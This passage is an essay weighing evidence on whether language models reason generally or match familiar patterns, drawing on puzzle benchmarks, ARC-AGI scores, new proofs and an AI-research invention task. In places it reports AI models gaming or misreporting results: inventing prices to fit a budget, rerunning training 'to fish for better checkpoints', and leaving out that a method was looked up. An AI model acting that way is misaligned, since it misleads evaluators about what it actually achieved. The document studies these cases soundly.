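A trace in *BeyondBench* (2025) hints at the second cause. A small Qwen model attempted the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, made an illegal move at move 23, continued, and wrote at move 63 that it had finished. The puzzle takes 127 moves, and 63 is the right number for six disks. This error resembles the four-letter answers that the networks gave to five-letter questions, but one trace could be a coincidence.

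Failure on River Crossing looks more like a missing procedure. At 99.9 percent accuracy per move, a model would complete the 11 crossings needed for three pairs about 99 percent of the time, yet Claude usually went wrong at the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large versions of the puzzle are rare on the web. Rarity can't easily explain failure with three pairs, because people have told that puzzle for centuries with three jealous husbands and their wives. The version with actors and agents is less familiar, so giving models both would show whether the wording caused the failure. Choosing a crossing is also harder than choosing the next disk in Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule determines each move.

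The experiment that supplied the algorithm is weaker evidence than it seems. The models probably already knew the Tower of Hanoi algorithm. The Checker Jumping algorithm tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have to search for the solution.

### Longer counting, logic and travel problems

Malek and colleagues, who wrote the "unpuzzles", also generated simple tasks that they could lengthen. In one, models counted how often certain words occur in a paragraph. In paragraphs of at least 150 words, with five attempts at each problem, GPT-4o solved every problem with one word to count but only 30 percent of those with six. The reasoning model o1 solved 95 percent of those with six, but fewer than 40 percent when it had to count three or more words in texts of at least 2,000 words. The counting method is the same in longer problems, so the likely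 causes of failure are slips and difficulty keeping several counts at once.

In a logic task, models chose which of four sets of true and false values made a formula true. As the formulas grew from four levels of nesting to eight and then twelve, o1's accuracy fell from 100 to 73 to 35 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. Each level can double the size of a formula, so accuracy could fall steeply even if a model had a correct procedure. But Malek and colleagues also found that models looked for shortcuts to eliminate options, which works only on small formulas.

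A related task varied familiarity separately from length. Models had to find the negation of a formula whose parts were named with single letters, words about films or random 20-character strings. Malek and colleagues attribute the lower scores with random strings partly to unfamiliarity. At twelve levels, o1 scored 75 percent with letters and 62 percent with random strings. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82 percent with both, and GPT-4o did worst with the film words. Random strings are also harder to copy, so these results are weak evidence for the distribution hypothesis. DeepSeek-R1 scored 15 percent on the shortest formulas and 82 percent on the longest ones with letters. Guessing would score higher than 15 percent, so a problem with the answer format seems more likely than a failure of logic.

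Travel planning has a different pattern. Models had to find a route that visited a required number of cities within a budget. On problems with 20 cities, DeepSeek-R1 solved 55 percent when it had to visit five of them, but 5 percent when it had to visit eight. Each added stop multiplies the number of possible routes, which casts doubt, for this task, on Malek and colleagues' claim that their tasks become more tedious but not more difficult. The models often tried a few routes and declared the problem impossible, or made up prices that fitted the budget. They had stopped searching, so these failures aren't slips in a sound method.

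### The 8-puzzle and the list of legal moves

The 8-puzzle is a three-by-three version of the 15 puzzle, and no board needs more than 31 moves. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 50 boards without tools. The best, GPT-5-Thinking, solved 8 percent with plain instructions and 30 percent with examples of a search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one board with each prompt, and most of its failures came from illegal moves.

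GPT-5-Thinking's total success rate rose to 68 percent when it could make up to three more attempts from the last legal position, with a description of the error and the length of the shortest solution. Its successes took 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens on average.

An error rate of one in a thousand moves can't explain these scores, because it would spoil only about 3 percent of 31-move solutions. Sinha and colleagues also found that GPT-5 could complete more than 2,100 steps of their adding task in a single reply. Its difficulty with the 8-puzzle must therefore come mainly from demands that the adding task left out, such as finding a route and tracking a changing board.

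Schepanowski and Ling tested planning separately from tracking the board. They gave each model the current board and a list of legal moves, asked for one move, updated the board and asked again. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board every time, which ended the attempt. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to track the board.

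But each request in this test showed only the previous move, so a model couldn't tell whether it had seen a board before, and the instructions prohibited only undoing that move. They also asked for only a number as the answer, which may have discouraged longer planning. A perfect planner would still have succeeded by working out a full solution at each turn and playing the first move. GPT-5-Thinking, however, had already found full solutions to 30 percent of the same boards, so its score of zero can't mean that it was unable to plan. The models failed even with the list of moves, but a fairer test would have shown every earlier board and asked for a complete plan before each move.

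### Newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy again started high and then dropped abruptly, often by more than 50 percent. They propose that accuracy would fall gradually in a model with a real algorithm and abruptly in one that relies on learned patterns.

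That test doesn't work for the Tower of Hanoi. A model that makes every move with 99.9 percent accuracy would solve 60 percent of nine-disk puzzles, 36 percent with ten disks, 13 percent with eleven and 2 percent with twelve. Plotted by number of disks, these results look like a collapse, though the model follows the same algorithm throughout. Utsho and colleagues themselves give the formula for this curve. The accuracy of single moves would be more informative than the curve's shape.

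The puzzle size at which models collapse is not fixed either. The models Apple tested in 2025 failed on Blocks World, but Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved most of the similar tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues.

*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested which errors cause models to fail on six kinds of grid puzzle, such as joining numbered islands with bridges. GPT-5 mini, the best model tested, solved 71 percent of the easy puzzles and 24 percent of the hard ones. The researchers took the beginning of a correct solution, inserted a particular kind of error and let a model continue. Committing early to a wrong path, or making a move that broke a rule, lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Repeating earlier reasoning, one of the most common patterns in the models' working, did not measurably lower accuracy.

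Maniparambil and colleagues then gave a model a tool that listed the remaining constraints, such as how many bridges each island still needed. This raised accuracy on the hard bridge puzzles by 10 percent, while a tool that only redrew the grid lowered it. They conclude that the main difficulty is reading the constraints off the grid, not reasoning about them. The gain is evidence that this difficulty causes some of the failures, but the model still failed many of the hard puzzles with the tool, so it can't be the only cause.

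## Can success on new tasks settle the question?

The Tower of Hanoi and the 8-puzzle are old and famous, so a model that solves them may have trained on them. Success on a problem unlike anything in the training data would be much better evidence of general reasoning. But leading models have trained on much of what people have written, and researchers have no agreed way to show that a problem is absent from that material.

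The results of 2026 still refute the narrowest form of the distribution hypothesis, that a model can solve only close copies of problems it has seen. AI proved theorems that nobody had proved before, and the best models won unpublished games without being told the rules. It is less clear how far these successes went beyond familiar methods.

### What is out of distribution for a model trained on the web?

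It used to be easier to test a program on data unlike anything it had seen. A researcher could train it to recognise cats and dogs, then show it a horse. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, describes the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data as "ill-defined" for models trained on open-ended material, because nobody can verify that a category was missing from the training data. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary "blurry" for language models.

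*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoided the problem by starting with a toy model trained only on simple stories generated by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors. The researchers could then put one typo in a chosen share of the words and be confident that typos were new to the model. Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial model can be that confident about it, so researchers rely on substitutes.

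A common kind of new task is one that appeared after the model's training data ends. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a video game released after that date. But the game is a sequel, and there is plenty of advice online about the original, so even though the exact task was new, the release date doesn't show that the skill it required was new to the model.

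Keeping a test secret has a similar weakness, because a model that cannot memorise the answers can still practise the type of question. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on the unseen half too.

Because Olmo 3's training data is public, Spiesberger and colleagues could also search it for matches to test questions. They searched everything from the later stages of training and a 1 percent sample of the pre-training text. They then used a language model to judge whether the closest matches posed the same task as a test question, posed a more general one or supplied the key idea. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such match, as did 76 percent of those from the programming contest site Codeforces. The data for reinforcement learning also contained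 at least 49.5 percent of a logic benchmark word for word, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed.

The true shares could be higher, since the search covered so little of the pre-training text. But the definition of a match is broad. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and almost any large collection of Python code will contain one. By this definition, a student who has taken a programming course would also count as having seen the test. A thorough enough search would probably find a match for every common skill, but that wouldn't show how much reasoning a model still has to do to solve the problems.

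Researchers can instead invent tasks with rules that exist nowhere else. These tasks still have familiar parts, and they stop being new once the designers publish examples.

Passing one unfamiliar test doesn't guarantee passing another either. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other collections of sentence pairs. One model scored 86.0 percent on one collection and 49.7 percent on another, where guessing would score 50 percent.

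Boglioni and colleagues also tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning. From each score they subtracted the score predicted by the model's accuracy on the ordinary test at that point, then checked whether the remainders for different collections rose and fell together. They found no consistent pattern, as two collections could move together in one model and in opposite directions in another. These were older models doing one kind of task, but the result is a reason not to infer a general ability from a single test, however new it is.

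### The ARC-AGI series

The longest-running attempt to test models on invented tasks began with the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

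efficiency = difficulty of the generalisation / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose a model finishes a new game in 40 moves after practising on 100,000 similar games, while a person who has never played anything like it takes 80 moves. The model plays better, but the person is far more efficient by Chollet's measure, because the model's experience includes the 100,000 practice games.

Each task in Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the hidden tasks scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the series. ARC-AGI-2 has harder tasks of the same kind. At least two members of the public solved each one, out of up to ten who tried it, so a typical person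 might not solve them all.

Scores on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark approached 100 percent in less than two years. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported a score of 3 percent for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid problems with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, which is the median among people who completed the level. About 500 members of the public took part in the human tests. These are some of the results that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, has published:

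| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

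When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), leading models scored under 1 percent. Scores later rose, partly because of a change in how the models were tested. OpenAI found that the official set-up deleted a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move. The set-up also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

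GPT-5.6 Sol's weights were the same in both runs, so a large part of its failure was not caused by the games being unfamiliar. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games, which puts the model ten points behind people with better settings, rather than 35.

The models themselves improved too. On ARC Prize's own set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The scores near 100 percent for OpenAI's models come from a set-up that is adapted to them and preserves their reasoning.

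### Did practice on similar games raise the scores?

The games behind these scores are "semi-private". ARC Prize doesn't publish them, but it has to send them to a company's servers to test the company's models. Developers can also study the 25 public games and generate thousands more like them. They have a motive to, since companies advertise the results. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes the model's score on ARC-AGI-3. The first scores near 100 percent came six months after the test's release, which gave developers enough time to train models on many similar games.

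The table contains some evidence of narrow skill. Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7 percent of ARC-AGI-2 but scored under 3 percent on the games. If it had learned a general way to discover unfamiliar rules, it should have done better on the games. But the games also require exploration and a good memory, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that a poor set-up can hide much of a model's ability.

The records of GPT-6 Astra's play show more about how it played than its score does. The model wrote itself notes in an invented shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a plan to move two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze game, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. A model replaying a stored solution would not need any of this. However, a well-practised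 routine for analysing games could leave the same records, and that routine may have come from training on similar games.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 96.7 percent on the adapted set-up with its reasoning effort set to "none". This could mean that playing such games had become almost automatic, like a practised skill. But the model may have done some reasoning in its visible text, so the result is only weak evidence of that.

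GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, and it considers this result a milestone. But the measure counts only actions taken within a game and leaves out earlier practice, which is a large part of the experience in Chollet's formula. People also bring experience from other games and everyday life, and nobody knows how to measure the two on the same scale.

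A model's improvement during a test is easier to measure. Epoch AI does this with a complex board game. *The Epoch Brief* reported in July 2026 that models struggled to learn from experience. A few months later, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identified three models that improved substantially over ten playthroughs: Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. Knowing the rules from training might raise a model's first score, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the tenth game goes better than the first.

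When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a full score would not prove that a model has artificial general intelligence, and it maintained that position when GPT-6 Astra came close to one. The benchmark's games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems.

### New theorems

Training on copies of a test can't explain a proof that nobody had found before. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

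In May, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a well-known open problem in a single attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, some collection of loops covers every link exactly twice. The same model scored 7.8 percent on ARC Prize's games.

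No training data can have contained these proofs, so the models can't have copied leaked answers. Success by chance is also very unlikely, because every step of a long proof has to be valid. In 2025, Sotala doubted that models of this kind could handle "any kind of novel reasoning". If a proof of an open conjecture counts as novel reasoning, the 2026 results show that they can.

These successes are weaker evidence that models can reason equally well about anything, partly because people helped with some of the proofs. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A model that can complete a proof along a promising route might not have found that route alone. This objection doesn't apply to the problem that OpenAI's model solved in one attempt.

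Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning, because a computer can check many answers and proofs. By 2026, a leading model had probably practised mathematics more than almost any other kind of reasoning. So although the Riemann hypothesis was unsolved, working on it meant proving theorems, which was very familiar work. Automatic checking also lets a system make many attempts and discard the failures, so we can learn little from a published proof about how reliable each attempt was.

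*First Proof*, a project run by mathematicians, gives some idea of how models solve research problems. The organisers collected ten problems from colleagues in many fields and paid experts to grade the answers. In June 2026, the best system solved six or seven, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). That system could consult several models when it got stuck. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, the model at its core, solved four or five on its own. The models were especially good at finding obscure references and trying well-known techniques in new settings. One solution used a strategy that the people who posed the problem had thought of but found too tedious to carry out.

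This fits the view that models succeed by searching familiar methods more widely than a person could. But most human proofs also combine known techniques, and people still count that as reasoning. First Proof also tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced problems.

To find out how far a model went beyond its training, mathematicians would have to sort a proof's ideas into those already in the literature and those that are new. They can't judge this from the theorem's fame, since a problem may stay open either because it needs a new idea or because nobody has combined the old ones correctly.

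### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tried to test invention more directly, in a field where experiments are slow and their results are noisy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. The task had a known human solution that neither model had seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

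On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique produced 35 percent of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time. Even that small gain seems to have come from methods the model already knew. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5's gain at 2 percent, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance variation. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An automatic score would have counted these gains, so the researchers had to exclude them after reading the transcripts.

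Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention the method in its own write-up, but it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Its score therefore can't show whether it was better at inventing than GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of this kind works only until the solution enters the training data, which happened here within months.

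The original interpretation also had a problem, because the newer models knew about SDPO and still didn't match the published result. Claude Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing it after several unsuccessful experiments. The older Claude Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. So part of the original failure was in carrying out the idea rather than finding it. If a model that knows the method gets, say, 60 percent of the gain, then 40 points of GPT-5.6 Sol's 85-point shortfall may have nothing to do with invention.

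The comparison was also demanding, because SDPO worked well enough to publish and many human attempts to invent a training technique fail. To compare models with people fairly, Epoch AI would have to give the same task and budget to researchers who didn't know SDPO.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it had models improve an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. The models had no internet access. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked best all resembled published ones.

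Models do better when someone else chooses the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave them eight unpublished AI research problems. The model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, though with so few tasks, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37.

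Claude Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models in Epoch AI's main comparison, so it may have succeeded because models have improved or because a problem is easier to work on when someone else has defined it. Its success does show that current models can solve unpublished research problems. But it may have already learned how to design good experiments from the many thousands of papers on machine learning.

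### A wider distribution or general reasoning?

A defender of the distribution hypothesis can accept all these successes by arguing that the training distribution has grown very wide. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* quotes Thane Ruthenis, who holds that a model finds the closest "template problem" in a vast store and fills in the details. In his view, models improve by gaining more templates and finding closer matches, while people can build a new mental model of the actual problem and keep correcting it until it fits.

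The alternative is that varied training, especially reinforcement learning, has taught models procedures for problems they don't recognise. The models explore, propose a rule, test it and revise it. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games look like this process, and so does o4-mini's work on the large river-crossing puzzle, where it found that its first plan was wrong.

The two readings can be hard to tell apart, because a model could have a template for exploring unfamiliar problems. Ruthenis also expects the two ways of solving problems to eventually produce the same results. Until then, the two readings lead to different expectations in at least three cases.

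If the wide-distribution reading is right, models should score low on a new kind of test and improve as developers train on similar material. If models reason generally, even those finished before the test's release should do well on it immediately. The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 seem to support the wide-distribution reading, but they came from a set-up that deleted the models' reasoning. The next test in the series could give a clearer answer if ARC Prize runs older models on it with suitable settings from the first day.

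Work that can't be checked automatically offers another test. If success depends on practice, models should remain weaker at such work, because developers can't easily reward correct answers. If models have learned to reason generally, that ability should carry over from mathematics and programming. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. This suggests that success depends on practice, although a model can also fail such tasks because it doesn't know what the organisation wants. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling with the original Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. But a computer can easily tell whether a player has won, so this progress is consistent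 with both explanations.

The readings also differ on problems that are rare but easy. A model that relies on templates should fail some of these problems even if it has a great many templates, much as Bhatia's network failed sliding puzzles that were one move from being solved, though the failures would be harder to find. A general reasoner should have few such failures, once experimenters have allowed for other causes such as poor vision.

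The most direct experiment would be to leave a whole subject, such as graph theory (the mathematics of networks), out of a model's training, then give the model the definitions in a prompt and see how much of the subject it could work out. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that nobody has yet tried a strict separation of training and test material, verified on open data. It would be hard to do, because all the standard filters they tested, used together, removed only 11 percent of the equivalents of Codeforces problems and under 1 percent of those for MBPP. A model trained on what was left could seem to work out the subject when it was remembering it.
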